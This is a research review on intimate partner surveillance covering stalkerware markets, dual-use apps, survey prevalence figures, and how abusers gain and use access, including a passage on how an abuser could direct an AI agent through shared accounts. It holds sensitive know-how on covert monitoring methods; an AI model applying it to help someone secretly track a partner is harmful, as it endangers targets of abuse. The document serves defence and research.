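# Stalkerware and intimate partner surveillance: what the research says about misuse of AI agents

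## What is intimate partner surveillance, and why does ordinary security fail against it?

Intimate partner violence (IPV) is physical, sexual or psychological abuse, including stalking, by a current or former partner. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) defines partners to include spouses, boyfriends and girlfriends, and anyone a person has dated or "hooked up" with. A man who smashes his girlfriend's phone each time he suspects her of cheating is abusing her even if he never hits her, and he has also cut her off from anyone she might have called.

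Intimate partner surveillance is watching a current or former partner's location, messages or activity without their free consent. It requires no special equipment; a husband who reads the texts on his wife's phone while she sleeps is doing it. It is a form of technology-facilitated abuse, which is the use of digital tools to monitor, harass, impersonate or control someone. The abuser is the person who watches or harasses, the target is the person being watched or harassed, and a survivor is a target who has sought help or left.

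Stalkerware is software sold to private individuals that secretly monitors another person's device. For example, a man pays for an app advertised as a way to catch a cheating partner, then reads his girlfriend's messages on his own computer. A dual-use app has a legitimate purpose, such as finding a lost phone, but an abuser can also use it to monitor a partner. A family locator that lets a mother see that her son has reached school also lets a husband see that his wife has stopped on the way home. App stores have offered both kinds of app together. *Mobile Spyware in Abusive Relationships*, Doerfler's slides for the US Federal Trade Commission, reproduces the results of one search for a way to track a wife, which ranged from a "cheating spouse tracker" to an ordinary family locator.

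### How common it is

The most direct recent figure comes from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which reported in March 2026 that 10.2% of women have had an intimate partner who monitored or tracked their location. FRA ran the survey with the EU's statistical office and its gender-equality institute, using over 100,000 interviews across all 27 member states. The figure covers only location, so it excludes women whose partners read their messages but did not track where they were.

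An Australian figure is larger because it counts far more kinds of behaviour. eSafety's *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026), from the country's online safety regulator, cites a representative sample of over 4,500 adults, of whom 51% had at some time experienced technology-facilitated abuse of any sort, from anyone. Of those, 37% said it happened in a current or former intimate relationship, which comes to nearly one adult in five. Much of this is probably harassment rather than spying, if American data are a guide. Among people who faced stalking with technology in 2019, according to the US Department of Justice, 66% received unwanted calls, voice messages or texts, while 22% said the offender spied on them with listening devices, cameras or monitoring software and 14% said the offender used an electronic tracker or tracking app. (Those stalkers include strangers and acquaintances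 as well as partners.)

Other large surveys measure partner abuse carefully but barely cover technology. *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (Zhang Kudon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), written for the CDC, uses answers from 15,609 US adults to estimate that 12.2% of women and 4.2% of men have been stalked by a partner at some time. It defines stalking as repeated harassing or threatening tactics that left the person afraid or worried about their safety. The published figure does not separate stalking by phone from stalking in person. The survey also found that 18.6% of women and 13.9% of men said a partner had kept tabs on them by demanding to know where they were and what they were doing, which requires no technology. The response rate was only 16.5%, and the sample left out unhoused people and those in institutions.

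*Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026), from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), estimates that 7.9% of people aged 16 and over experienced abuse of any kind by a partner or ex-partner in the year to March 2026, up from 6.1% the year before. ONS thinks part of the rise is real, but a change to its questionnaire probably affected the size of the increase.

All of these surveys miss some victims, because people who have not noticed the surveillance cannot report it and people who have noticed may be afraid to. CDC's *NISVS Frequently Asked Questions* lists the fear that someone at home will overhear the interview or see the answers among the reasons people stay silent. Researchers also disagree on what they are counting. *Defining and Conceptualizing Technology-Facilitated Abuse ("Tech Abuse")*, a global study of expert opinion, found 149 terms and 81 measurement tools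 in the literature alone. The European, American and Australian percentages therefore measure different things and should not be used to rank countries.

### An attacker who lives in the house

Security engineers work from a threat model, a description of who might attack a system, what that attacker can reach and what they want. They usually assume the attacker is a stranger in another place who wants money or data. Rosanna Bellini, who studies abusive partners, notes that designers of anti-phishing and anti-fraud measures mostly have this financially motivated attacker in mind and can overlook one who wants to coerce and control. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) cites a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security, which together anticipated 29 kinds of attacker but almost entirely omitted domestic abusers.

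*A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) describes what an abusive partner can do as an attacker. It draws on 11 focus groups with 39 survivors in New York City and interviews with 50 professionals who work with survivors, including case workers, lawyers and police officers.

Abusers often own the target's devices or control her accounts from the start. Twenty participants described abusers who had paid for the target's phone, and 27 described control over her accounts, frequently through a shared family plan that gave the abuser her call history. Twenty-eight participants described targets who had shared their passwords as a proof of trust while the relationship was good. When it turned bad, abusers demanded passwords with threats ("give me your password or get out of my house"). An abuser who still lacked the password could guess it, or go through the phone when the target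 was not looking. Many participants spoke of "hacking", but they usually meant that the abuser knew enough about the target to answer her security questions. Separation does not necessarily end the abuser's access. In at least ten cases the abuser had given a phone to the couple's child, and the other parent may have no right to take it away.

Account compromise is an abuser's unwanted access to a target's email, cloud, social or messaging account. Abusers used it to read messages and delete evidence that the target had been collecting. Some changed the password and registered their own phone number for the login codes, so the target's attempts to recover the account went through the abuser. One woman's abuser impersonated her to potential employers and sabotaged the meetings she had set up.

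The numbers show how many participants raised a subject, not how common it is. The sample is also skewed: every survivor in it was a woman, and all but one said she no longer lived with her abuser. Participants feared spyware a great deal, and 15 suspected it, usually because the abuser knew things he should not have known. Only three cases were confirmed, for instance by a shop that inspected the device. By contrast, participants gave 47 accounts of abusers tracking a phone through location services such as anti-theft and family-safety features.

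Freed and colleagues call the typical attacker in these stories a UI-bound (user interface-bound) adversary. He gets past the login by using the real password or making the target unlock the phone, and then uses only the ordinary screens and settings. He has the same privileges as the rightful user, so he does not need to break into the operating system or use forensic tools.

Most defences therefore fail to detect the abuser, who enters the correct password and uses features open to any user. Freed and colleagues suggest that a service could look for behaviour that differs from the rightful user's, or that a phone could open a harmless set of files for one password and the private set for another. They acknowledge problems with the second idea. Such tools do not hide their own presence, an abuser might well find them suspicious, and the target would have to use one correctly while being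 threatened. More modestly, they propose that companies review new features from an abuser's point of view before release. For example, an app that shows the user's recent locations on its welcome screen may be of little use to her but very useful to an abuser who can see her screen.

### Why the usual protections give way

Levy and Schneier extend the argument from abusive couples to families, friends and carers. They attribute the failures of ordinary security to four features of close relationships: the attacker's motives are mixed and often emotional, the two people share physical space, one usually has power over the other, and each knows a great deal about the other's life.

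A password keeps out people who don't know it, but a partner may have watched the target type it, been given it as a sign of trust, or be able to demand it. Security questions ask for things partners tell each other, such as a mother's maiden name or a favourite pet. Facebook once offered a backup check in which users identified people they knew from photographs, which a spouse would also pass. Two-factor authentication adds a code sent to the phone, but the phone is often within the partner's reach, and the code may appear on its locked screen. Fingerprints do no better against someone in the same bed. Levy and Schneier mention a woman who unlocked her husband's phone with his hand while he slept.

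Using ownership to decide who gets access fails in a different way, because the system is working as its designers intended. Companies tend to treat a household as one customer and the person who pays as the one entitled to see the data. An Australian man stalked his ex-girlfriend through an app that reported her car's location. He had the car's registration details because he had helped her buy it. The opposite mistake is to assume that only one person uses a "personal" device. Automatically copying messages from a phone to its owner's tablet is convenient, but it can expose them to the whole family if they share the tablet.

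Security design also often relies on making an attack take more effort than it is worth, which works less well against someone who is jealous or obsessed, or who simply has time. Schneier recalls opening a four-digit padlock at home as a child by trying the combinations. Ten thousand possibilities might deter a burglar, but he had unlimited access to the lock and nothing better to do that day.

### The same setting, agreed or forced

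A phone company can't treat every case of one partner tracking the other as an attack, because many couples willingly share their locations. They do it so that dinner is ready when they get home, or so that someone knows where they are on a late walk. The same person can also use location sharing for both care and control. Levy and Schneier give the example of a husband who wants to see when his wife sets off for home so that he can start cooking, but also wants to be sure she isn't going near a certain person's house.

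Suppose three women share their location with their husbands. The first turned sharing on because she likes her husband to know when she is on her way, the second did so after her husband threatened to throw her out, and the third doesn't know it is on. The provider may hold the same record for all three, showing that one account shares its location with another. Monitoring logins would not help either, because a remote website is very unlikely to detect that someone is signing in under threat of violence, as Levy and Schneier observe.

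Couples often have no agreement about privacy that could settle whether access was consensual. For *Talking about privacy always feels like opening a can of worms*, Amirkhani, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people about phones in everyday relationships and found that partners often avoid the subject on purpose, which the researchers call "privacy silence". Some thought privacy unnecessary between intimates or assumed the other would respect their limits, while others wanted to avoid a quarrel. Twenty interviews are too few to show how widespread this is, but they do show that silence is weak evidence of consent. A shared password is not much stronger evidence, because it usually opens everything, so someone who shares hers to let a partner choose the music also gives access to her messages. Other people's views of what is normal are no more reliable, and eSafety points to research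 in which young people dismissed constant texting or location tracking as signs of love.

### Finding it is not the end of it

The usual advice for dealing with an intruder is to change the password, remove the software or open a new account. When the intruder is an abusive partner, each of these steps alerts the abuser. Levy and Schneier call this the "blank slate" problem, and say that cutting off an attacker's access without an innocent explanation may be the worst thing a target can do. Some products made it even harder to cut off access discreetly. When Levy and Schneier were writing, an iPhone user who stopped sharing her location with someone triggered an explicit notice in their message thread.

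Freed and colleagues warn that removing spyware can provoke more severe violence. An attorney in their study described a client who preferred to put up with digital harassment because she believed that reporting it would put her in more danger. Professionals also told the researchers that a new phone, one the abuser does not own, is among the first things they recommend, but that many survivors cannot afford one. For these reasons, advocates begin with safety planning, which means working out how an abuser may react before changing or removing anything he would notice.

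### Where an AI agent fits

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as search, email or a phone's functions. For example, it might arrange a dinner by checking a calendar, finding a restaurant and sending the invitation. A connected account is an account or data source that an agent is allowed to read or act on, such as email, a calendar or shared location. An agent that works through someone's login can do whatever that login allows, and so can a UI-bound adversary. None of the surveys or interviews above studied agents, so this comparison is an inference from how agents and UI-bound adversaries work.

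An abuser can use an AI agent against a target in three ways. He can set up an agent on the target's own device, or change what an existing one does, and a check of the device could reveal this. He can also run an agent on his own phone or computer and connect it to accounts the couple share or to which he has the password. That agent could read the target's calendar every morning with nothing installed on her phone. It might leave a trace in an account's list of logins and connected apps, but she can check that list only if she can still get into the account. Finally, his agent can work only from outside sources, such as public posts and purchasable records, with no access to her devices or accounts, and this may leave no trace on her side.

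## Which apps are used to watch partners, and how many of them are ordinary apps?

Interviews with survivors show how abusers get into phones and accounts, but not which apps abusers can find when they search for one. Chatterjee, Doerfler and colleagues made the first study of that market in *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (2018). They concluded that thousands of apps could be used to watch a partner and that most of them were dual-use, meaning they also had a legitimate purpose.

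### Searching as an abuser would

The researchers began with phrases an abuser might type, such as "how to spy on my husband". They ran each query that search engines suggested as a new search, collected its suggestions in turn, and stopped when no new ones appeared or the list reached a set limit. They call this snowball searching. On the open web, they found video guides, forums and blog posts comparing spy apps, as well as overt spyware that vendors sold from their own websites. Vendors typically promised that the spyware would copy texts, calls, chats and location while staying invisible on the target's phone, and buyers could view the results on a web page.

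The researchers then searched Google Play, the main Android app store, for three months and Apple's store for two weeks. Many of the results had nothing to do with surveillance, so the team filtered them with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into categories. The classifier scored each app on its store description, and people checked the apps that scored high enough. An app counted as dual-use if it met three conditions: its main purpose was to let somebody else collect data, track location or control the device; it ran after setup without any action by the phone's current user; and a target would most likely not want it there.

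Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues later repeated the searches in more languages for *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (2022). They report that the 2018 searches returned 14,461 Google Play apps, of which 2,473, or about one in six, were dual-use.

Most of these apps had an ordinary purpose, such as finding lost phones, recording calls, copying texts to another device, or letting families and employers see where people were. One forum user asked for a hidden app that would show where his wife had been, and someone recommended an anti-theft app from the official store.

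Chatterjee and colleagues also asked whether developers knew about this use, and found that some openly promoted it. Adverts for other apps appeared when people searched for ways to spy on a partner, and some blog posts on the subject redirected readers to an app maker's website. The researchers also posed as an abuser and wrote to customer support for apps inside and outside the official stores. Some replies condoned watching a partner, but at least one warned against it.

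The team tested 40 apps that claimed to detect spyware by installing them one at a time on a phone that already had surveillance apps and recording what each one flagged. None was adequate, because they did not treat the dual-use apps as a threat. The researchers described the state of the art in detection as noticing that a phone runs hot or feeling spied on.

These findings describe the market in 2018. After the team reported them, Google banned couple-tracking apps and extended its restrictions on adverts and store searches, so the app counts and anti-spyware results should not be treated as current.

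### Fifteen languages and two totals

The 2018 searches were in English and used the US version of Google Play. In 2020 Almansoori and colleagues translated the queries into 14 other languages, had native speakers correct them, and searched Google Play for 47 days with settings for 27 countries. They collected 51,868 different apps.

Two totals from this study are cited, 854 and 3,988. The first is the number of dual-use apps that a researcher identified by hand. For each language, the team took 250 apps that the classifier had scored as likely to be dual-use and 100 that it had scored as unlikely, and one researcher labelled each app. This produced 5,250 labels and, after the team removed duplicates, 854 dual-use apps. The second is an estimate of the number of dual-use apps in the whole collection, or about one app in 13.

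The estimate is rough, and the evidence doesn't support much more precision than "a few thousand." According to the paper, it comes from multiplying the 8,226 apps with high scores by 41.7%, the average share of such apps that proved to be dual-use on inspection. But that gives about 3,430, which doesn't match the paper's estimate. The method also leaves out any dual-use app with a low score, so the true number could be higher than both figures.

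Almansoori and colleagues also widened the 2018 definition to include apps that work with a separate tracker in a car and apps that report when someone is online on WhatsApp. Only 605 of the 854 apps would have met the earlier definition. Just three of the apps labelled dual-use were openly described as usable for watching a partner.

Searching only in English would have missed 28% of the dual-use apps the team labelled. Google's protection was also much weaker in other languages. Its store returned nothing for just over half of the 41 English starting queries that explicitly mentioned tracking a partner (the paper's abstract gives 80%, but its table supports the lower figure), and small changes to a blocked query brought the results back. In nine of the 15 languages, the store blocked none of these queries. It also suggested such searches itself, including 97 in Indonesian or Malay and 56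 in Spanish, one of which translates as "track your husband".

Google Play is unavailable in China, so the team also searched four Chinese stores and found that 110 of 2,325 apps were dual-use. Only 17 of the 110 were also on Google Play. A list of dangerous apps compiled from one store in one language would therefore miss many that abusers elsewhere can download.

It is harder to say whether such apps have become rarer. Only 411 of the 2,473 dual-use apps found in 2018 were still on Google Play in 2020, and none of the couple trackers were. Almansoori and colleagues attribute this partly to Google's stricter rules, but note that many of the removed apps remained available in unofficial stores. They also report that English-language US searches found 563 dual-use apps, down from 2,473. This exaggerates the decline, because the 563 are only those in the hand-labelled sample. Their estimate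 for all English searches was 1,120, still less than half the 2018 figure. A further search in February 2022 produced an estimate of 2,025 across all the languages, but it lasted one day instead of 47. About two-thirds of the apps it returned had not appeared in 2020, so lists of these apps go out of date quickly.

The danger of a dual-use app depends mostly on who installed it and why, which its code doesn't show. The researchers tested whether a program could identify dual-use apps among 1,333 apps, using the permissions each one requested and the phone functions it called. At the setting that best avoided false alarms, 60% of the apps the program flagged were dual-use, and it missed 30% of the dual-use apps. When the researchers adjusted it to catch 96% of dual-use apps, most of the apps it flagged were harmless. One flagged app helps owners find a lost phone by making the phone respond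 to claps and whistles. The app requested more powerful permissions than a real location tracker did, but it could not be used to follow anyone.

### Parental control, inside and outside the store

Parental control is a convenient label for surveillance software. After US prosecutors indicted the makers of a spyware app called StealthGenie in 2014, some vendors seem to have stopped advertising to people with "cheating partners" and started advertising to parents and employers. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (Maier, Tanczer and Klausner, 2025) tested how well the label fits by comparing 20 parental-control apps from Google Play with 20 sideloaded ones, which customers must download from a vendor's website.

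The researchers searched for sideloaded apps using 15 phrases that a parent might type. Among 900 results, they found 44 Android apps that were not in Google's store, and they kept the 20 whose websites had the most traffic. They installed each app as its vendor instructed, used the phone normally for about half an hour, and examined the app's code, network traffic and privacy policy.

| | 20 apps from Google Play | 20 sideloaded apps |
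|---|---|---|
| Apps with a disguised name | 0 | 17 |
| Average number of permissions that Android classes as dangerous | 11.8 | 21 |
| Apps with no feature specific to parenting, such as time limits | 0 | 5 |
| Privacy policy that covers the app | 19 | 10 |
| Average number of third-party trackers in the code | 4.2 | 1.8 |

Many of the disguised apps had names and icons that looked like part of the phone's system. Only sideloaded apps offered features to log keystrokes, record the screen or switch on the camera remotely. Twelve sideloaded apps advertised monitoring of dating apps such as Tinder, whose users must be at least 18, which suggests that the vendors expected customers to watch adults. Seventeen of the store apps had safeguards against secret use, such as a permanent icon or regular reminders that monitoring was active, but the sideloaded apps largely lacked them.

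To measure the overlap with stalkerware, Maier and colleagues compared the internet addresses each app contacted with those listed in TinyCheck, a stalkerware detection tool. Eight of the 20 sideloaded apps matched, while 16 matched a second list from a French collective called Echap. The counts differ because the two lists classify dual-use apps differently. Google's built-in malware scanner flagged 13 of the 20, and 17 of the vendors told customers to turn it off. The TinyCheck list also matched four apps in Google's own store, including Life360, a family locator with over 100 million downloads, so a match doesn't prove that an app is built for secret spying.

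Some of the sideloaded apps also handled data carelessly. Three did not use the standard encryption that protects web traffic. Two of those sent sensitive data as readable text, and the third used its own encryption scheme, which researchers had already shown how to break. Another app sent the phone's location to an analytics company. The store apps had none of these encryption failures, but they contained more third-party trackers. Fifteen of them used a permission that makes an app harder to remove, compared with 16 of the sideloaded apps.

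### What stalkerware collects, and who else can read it

Apps sold mainly for secret monitoring collect far more than a phone's location. In *No Privacy Among Spies* (2023), Liu, Rao and colleagues analyzed 14 leading Android spyware apps, starting from a list that included 18 apps from the 2018 study. They read each app's code, rebuilt its techniques in a test app, and ran the spyware on their own phones to see what it sent.

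All 14 apps collected text messages, call logs, contacts, calendar entries, photos, location and information about the phone's other apps. Twelve could use the camera and ten the microphone without the target noticing, and 13 could hide their icons. The apps did this by misusing functions that Android provides for ordinary purposes, such as helping people with disabilities use a phone, so they didn't need to break into Android. Android normally protects users by asking them to approve an app's access to messages or location, but the abuser has the phone during installation and approves everything himself. He is again a UI-bound adversary for those few minutes, and afterwards he can monitor the phone from anywhere.

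The target's data is stored on the vendor's servers, where strangers may be able to read it. Liu and colleagues tested this with their own accounts and found that four of the apps exposed data on its way to the server. The worst, TheTruthSpy, sent everything unencrypted, including the abuser's email address and password, so someone on the same Wi-Fi network could have collected both. A flaw in the same company's service let one customer read data from another customer's target. Six apps kept photos, recordings or live streams at web addresses that required no login, although some would have been very hard to guess.

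TheTruthSpy kept uploading messages and photos after the licence had expired. Another app, Spyic, began uploading data during a free trial but let the customer see it only if he paid, and the company kept the data even if he never did. Two apps accepted commands by text message without properly checking who had sent them, and one of those commands could erase the phone. Liu and colleagues reported the problems to the vendors in June 2022 and had received no reply when they wrote the paper.

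A man who installs one of these apps on his wife's phone can read her messages, and may therefore also expose them to anyone who exploits the vendor's poor security. That exposure could last long after he has stopped reading them.

### Counting infected phones

Kaspersky's *Half of adults have experienced tech-enabled abuse, but most don’t recognize it* (2026) gives the latest count of detected stalkerware. The company, which sells security software, found that stalkerware had affected more than 34,000 of its users in 2024–2025 and 127,000 over five years. It also identified 33 stalkerware families it had not seen before.

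The 34,000 is a total for two years. Kaspersky counted 32,694 affected users in 2021 and 29,312 in 2022, and Kaspersky's *The State of Stalkerware in 2023* reports 31,031 for that year. Adding the 34,000 to those three figures gives almost exactly the five-year total. Detections have therefore dropped to roughly 17,000 a year, a little over half the 2023 level. They were far higher in 2019, when Kaspersky's *The State of Stalkerware in 2019* (2020) reported 67,500, up from 40,386 the year before.

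Part of the fall in detections may be real. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says in AV-Comparatives' *Stalkerware Detection Test 2025* that there are noticeably fewer stalkerware vendors than before. She suggests that action by US regulators has made the business less attractive, and that abusers have switched to cheap Bluetooth trackers to follow people. If she is right about the trackers, fewer detections would not mean fewer women being followed.

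A single company's count is also a poor guide to the trend, since it can change with the number of people who use its software. Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Annual Kaspersky report on stalkerware* described the 2021 figure as the lowest since Kaspersky began counting in 2018. But Liu and colleagues cite reports from two of Kaspersky's rivals, Norton and Avast. Norton reported a 63% rise in devices with spyware between September 2020 and May 2021, and Avast reported a 93% rise in the UK over a similar period.

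Kaspersky's number certainly understates how many people are affected, because it counts only people with Kaspersky's security software on their phones. Leaked customer records suggest how large the undercount is. Maier and colleagues cite a 2024 breach at mSpy, a stalkerware vendor, that exposed almost 2.4 million email addresses, whereas Kaspersky had detected mSpy on the phones of 899 users in 2023. An email address doesn't necessarily correspond to a monitored phone, and the addresses may go back many years, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Collections of software samples, such as an 8,421-sample Android corpus, can't show how many people are targeted because they count software rather than people.

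Surveys give much higher numbers, but they can overcount. Kaspersky commissioned interviews with 21,000 people in 21 countries, and 7% said someone had secretly installed stalkerware on their device. Some of them were probably mistaken, as 46% of respondents did not know what stalkerware was. Freed and colleagues also heard about far more suspected than confirmed cases of spyware.

Detection counts also exclude most of the apps described at the start of this section. Kaspersky counts only monitoring apps that meet the definition set by the Coalition Against Stalkerware, an alliance of companies, charities and researchers that it helped to found. Its total therefore excludes cases where a husband follows his wife with an ordinary family locator or signs in to her email.

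### Ban the capability, or show it to the person being watched?

Google removed couple-tracking apps after the 2018 study but allowed other dual-use apps to stay. Chatterjee and colleagues accepted that dual-use apps "will/should remain on stores" and wanted better detection tools for the people at risk.

The argument for leaving the apps in place is that the same feature is often both useful and harmful. Banning remote location tracking would deprive many people of a way to find a lost phone or a late child. The ban would also be easy to get around, because people can share location without a special tracking app, for example with an automation recipe (a stored rule in a phone's automation app that runs actions when a trigger occurs). An abuser who can no longer find a tracker in the store may also switch to a sideloaded app, which is likely to be better hidden and to collect more data.

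The argument for a ban is much stronger for secret recording. Maier and colleagues question whether parents need remote cameras and keystroke loggers at all. None of the 20 store apps they tested offered either, yet all 20 had features made for parents, so families would probably lose little if both were banned. Relying on a developer's stated purpose is a weak alternative, because many apps sold for child safety also offered to monitor Tinder.

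Persistent notice is a compromise between the two. The app may stay, but it must keep notifying the person who carries the phone that someone is monitoring it, through a permanent icon or a regular reminder. The 17 store apps that already do something like this show that it is practical. It also has little effect on honest users, because a mother who has told her son about the locator loses nothing when his phone reminds him. Maier and colleagues found that the few safeguards in sideloaded apps relied instead on unverified information from the installer, so an abuser could lie.

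A notice that tracking is on helps a woman who doesn't know her husband is tracking her. It helps much less if he has ordered her to leave the app on, because she already knows about it and removing it may put her in danger. None of these studies measured whether notices reduce abuse, so the argument for them is based on how the apps work. On that basis, it makes sense to ban disguised apps, keystroke logging and secret recording, but to allow location sharing if the app shows a notice that the person who set it up cannot turn off.

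Almansoori and colleagues point out that some dual-use apps run only on the abuser's own device and take their data from a tracker in the target's car or from her visible activity on a messaging service. Because these apps are never on her phone, they can't show her a notice there, and they leave no trace on it for her or a scanner to find.

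## How do abusers learn, choose and combine their methods?

Installing an app on the target's phone is only one of an abuser's options. Freed and colleagues identified 27 types of attack from their focus groups and interviews in New York, and sorted them into four categories. These types include both the ways an abuser gets access and what he does with it.

| Category | What the abuser relies on | Types of attack | Examples |
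|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership-based access | He owns or pays for the device or account | 7 | Taking the phone so that she can't call the police; tracking her through a family plan |
| Account or device compromise | He knows, guesses or extorts a password | 11 | Reading her messages; locking her out; impersonating her |
| Harmful messages or posts | He can reach her, or people she knows | 5 | Threats from a fake profile; harassing her friends |
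| Exposure of private information | He has something she wants to keep private | 4 | Posting intimate images; revealing a medical condition |

### When the abuser has no access

Harassing messages and exposure don't require access to the target's devices. Harassment often began or got worse when the couple separated and the abuser could no longer access the target's phone. One participant described more than 200 texts and 160 calls a day. Thirty participants said targets had sought court orders forbidding contact, but abusers often responded by using services that hid their number or by creating fake social media accounts. Survivors might be certain who was behind an account but have no way to prove it.

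An abuser also knows how to make a threat that only the target will recognise. For example, a photo of the street where the target's sister lives would look harmless to a moderator. One attorney told the researchers about abusers who posted coded threats like this, which other people and automatic filters may miss.

Exposure often starts as blackmail. The abuser threatens to reveal something if the target leaves or goes to the police, and carries out the threat as punishment if she does. At least 25 participants had experience of cases involving intimate images. Some abusers placed adverts in the target's name that offered sex and gave her address. More than 25 strangers a night rang the doorbell of one case manager's client.

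Abusers combine these methods, and access gained for one purpose is useful for others. One survivor's abuser, who had her passwords, took her phone and sent naked pictures of her to her friends from her own email and social media. Some abusers copied the target's contacts while they had access, so that they could trace her through friends and family if she changed her number or even her name. Tracking can also lead to violence in person. A case manager recalled an abusive partner who tracked a woman's phone to the case manager's workplace and kicked in the front door.

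### Which methods come up most often

The New York interviews show the range of methods but not how common each one is, and a German survey comes closer to ranking them. Ein Team gegen digitale Gewalt ("one team against digital violence"), an initiative that advises women's shelters, surveyed 175 professionals at shelters and counselling services and published the results in November 2026. *Die Hälfte aller gewalttätigen Partner greift auch mit Technik an* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) reports that 51% of these professionals' consultations involved abuse through technology. German police say the internet played a role in about 13% of partner-violence cases, but they can count only the cases they know about.

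*Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026), a summary by the Taiwan-based anoni.net community, reports how often each method came up per 100 consultations involving technology. Signing in to the woman's accounts and using her phone, a single category in the survey, came up 91.2 times, Bluetooth trackers 6.3 times and stalkerware 2.8 times. The most frequent single method, at 24.3, was linking the woman's messaging app to the abuser's computer so that he could read her chats. This is a standard feature of such apps, and he may need her unlocked phone only once to set it up.

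These figures are not percentages, although Schwarzbeck reports them that way. One consultation can produce several mentions, so a woman whose husband reads both her email and her chats may count twice in the largest category. The professionals also estimated the figures for the previous four weeks from memory, and those with an interest or training in the subject may have been more likely to respond. The survey covers abuse by relatives, friends, neighbours and colleagues as well as by partners. According to the survey report, the figures more likely understate the problem, because professionals don't always recognise digital abuse and women may be too ashamed to mention it.

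The ranking could be distorted if women notice an unfamiliar login more easily than a hidden tracker or a disguised app. But linking a messaging app came up almost nine times as often as stalkerware, so professionals would have to be missing most of the stalkerware for it to be the more common of the two. The ranking also fits the New York interviews, in which tracking through ordinary location services came up far more often than confirmed spyware. It seems safe to conclude that abusers mostly use the access they already have.

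### Learning from strangers

Some abusers get their methods from other people online. *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Tseng, Bellini and colleagues, 2020) draws on more than 200,000 posts that the researchers collected from five public, English-language forums in 2018 and 2019. Two of the forums turned out to be mostly advertising. In one, a user repeatedly posted the same spyware advert while a second user replied with messages such as "Hi", apparently to push the product up the search results.

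The other three were for people dealing with infidelity. One specialised in "investigative equipment", another in detecting deception, and the third was a Reddit community with about 80,000 subscribers that described itself as a safe place to ask for advice. The researchers read 250 random threads from each. They counted a thread as relevant if it discussed using technology to track a partner or otherwise invade their privacy, and 370 of the 750 threads qualified. Relevant threads made up 78% of the sample from the equipment forum, 51% from the deception forum and 18% from Reddit.

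Many members had found the forums through a web search, and some said a professional such as a therapist had recommended one. Most began by describing a suspected or confirmed affair and asking what to do next. Others had a technical question, such as how to read a wife's Facebook messages, and many admitted they had already been reading a partner's texts or emails. They wanted to find out what the partner had said in the past, to follow the partner's phone use and location from then on, or to identify the other man or woman.

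The advice depended largely on whether the person asking had physical access to the partner's phone or car. If so, members recommended software that recovers deleted texts, programs that record typing or the screen, hidden voice recorders and GPS trackers. If not, they suggested shared phone plans, cloud accounts, home router records and directories that match a phone number to a name. They also discussed persuading the partner to hand over full access, luring the partner with a fake profile, and hiring a private investigator.

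Members also changed methods when one stopped working. Many who read a partner's messages through a cloud account had started with the phone bill. When the bill showed fewer texts, they guessed the partner had moved to a messaging service the bill didn't itemise. One person asked for the best spyware to use without the partner's phone, and mentioned having the partner's Apple login. Members encouraged people in this position to use the login instead of spyware.

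Forum members taught each other a good deal about surveillance. Moderators of the equipment forum pinned guides for beginners. Members compared products and prices, posted their own programs, and offered one-to-one technical help. Tseng and colleagues call it "escalation" when someone makes a fairly innocent request and other members respond with ideas for starting or intensifying surveillance. In one case, a person asked for emotional support after a troubling discovery. Within about an hour, someone recommended "going into full snoop mode" with a hidden recorder and spyware, and later advised pretending that everything was back to normal while the monitoring continued.

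About a third of the threads that turned to surveillance escalated. The proportion was nearly the same on Reddit (35%), where the community was meant for support, as in the equipment forum (32%), which was meant for spying. Deciding what counts as escalation takes some judgement, but in a trial of 30 threads all three researchers agreed on 25.

Members tried to dissuade posters much less often, in only "a handful of instances". Some warned that constant snooping was unhealthy and would destroy whatever trust was left, and others mentioned the risk of a criminal record or of damaging a divorce case. When a man admitted to watching his partner through a home security system, someone told him, "You sound crazy to watch her like that!" Tseng and colleagues could not observe what posters did offline, so it is unknown how many took either kind of advice. Bellini describes more organised attempts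 at dissuasion, in intervention programmes that try to get abusive partners to take responsibility for their violence.

Forum posts have weaknesses as evidence. People may exaggerate or lie, and closed groups may behave differently from public ones. The two specialist forums were busiest between 2010 and 2015, and someone with the same question today might ask a chatbot. Still, the posts show abusers asking how to do things they don't yet know how to do, a stage that survivors usually can't see.

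### Learning from the device

An abuser may get ideas for misuse from the product itself, without being taught. In *Spy-oT*, Turk and Hutchings (2025) tested this with smart-home devices, which are internet-connected household equipment such as speakers, cameras and appliances. At two events of two hours each, one with 16 participants and one with 9, they handed out devices and asked participants to think aloud while working out how someone could misuse them.

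The participants found ways to harass people through messages or by changing things in their homes, gain access to devices, lock others out of them, and watch or listen to people. They also found ways to manipulate someone, such as by tampering with a shared calendar until the victim doubts her own memory.

Few of these ideas began with a theory to test. Participants started that way in only three cases, compared with 23 where they started by exploring the device's screens and menus and 19 where they started by handling the device itself. Turk and Hutchings report that people with very different levels of technical expertise all concentrated on non-technical attacks. Some also proposed more ambitious attacks, most of which were not achievable. One was to infect a device through its charging port, but the port carried no data. Another required an electromagnetic pulse generator.

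From this, Turk and Hutchings propose the "functionality-enabled" adversary, who gets ideas for abuse from a product's features and then uses those same features to carry them out, preferring whatever is easiest. The term "UI-bound adversary" describes what an abuser can do with a device, and the new term also covers how he thinks of it. If Turk and Hutchings are right, a company could anticipate much of the abuse by going through its own feature list. But the study's participants were given this task for an afternoon. A jealous husband has a particular person in mind and months to experiment, so he may well start with a goal more often than they did.

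Reports of real cases involve much the same features. In *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 advocates and three survivors in the United States, who described 39 instances of abuse through connected devices, from surveillance with hidden GPS trackers to harassment with thermostats and light bulbs. The researchers counted each combination of survivor, device and type of abuse separately, so the 39 instances could involve fewer than 39 survivors. They also chose interviewees who had encountered this kind of abuse, so the count doesn't measure how common it is. In the German survey, smart-home devices were mentioned only 3.2 times per 100 consultations.

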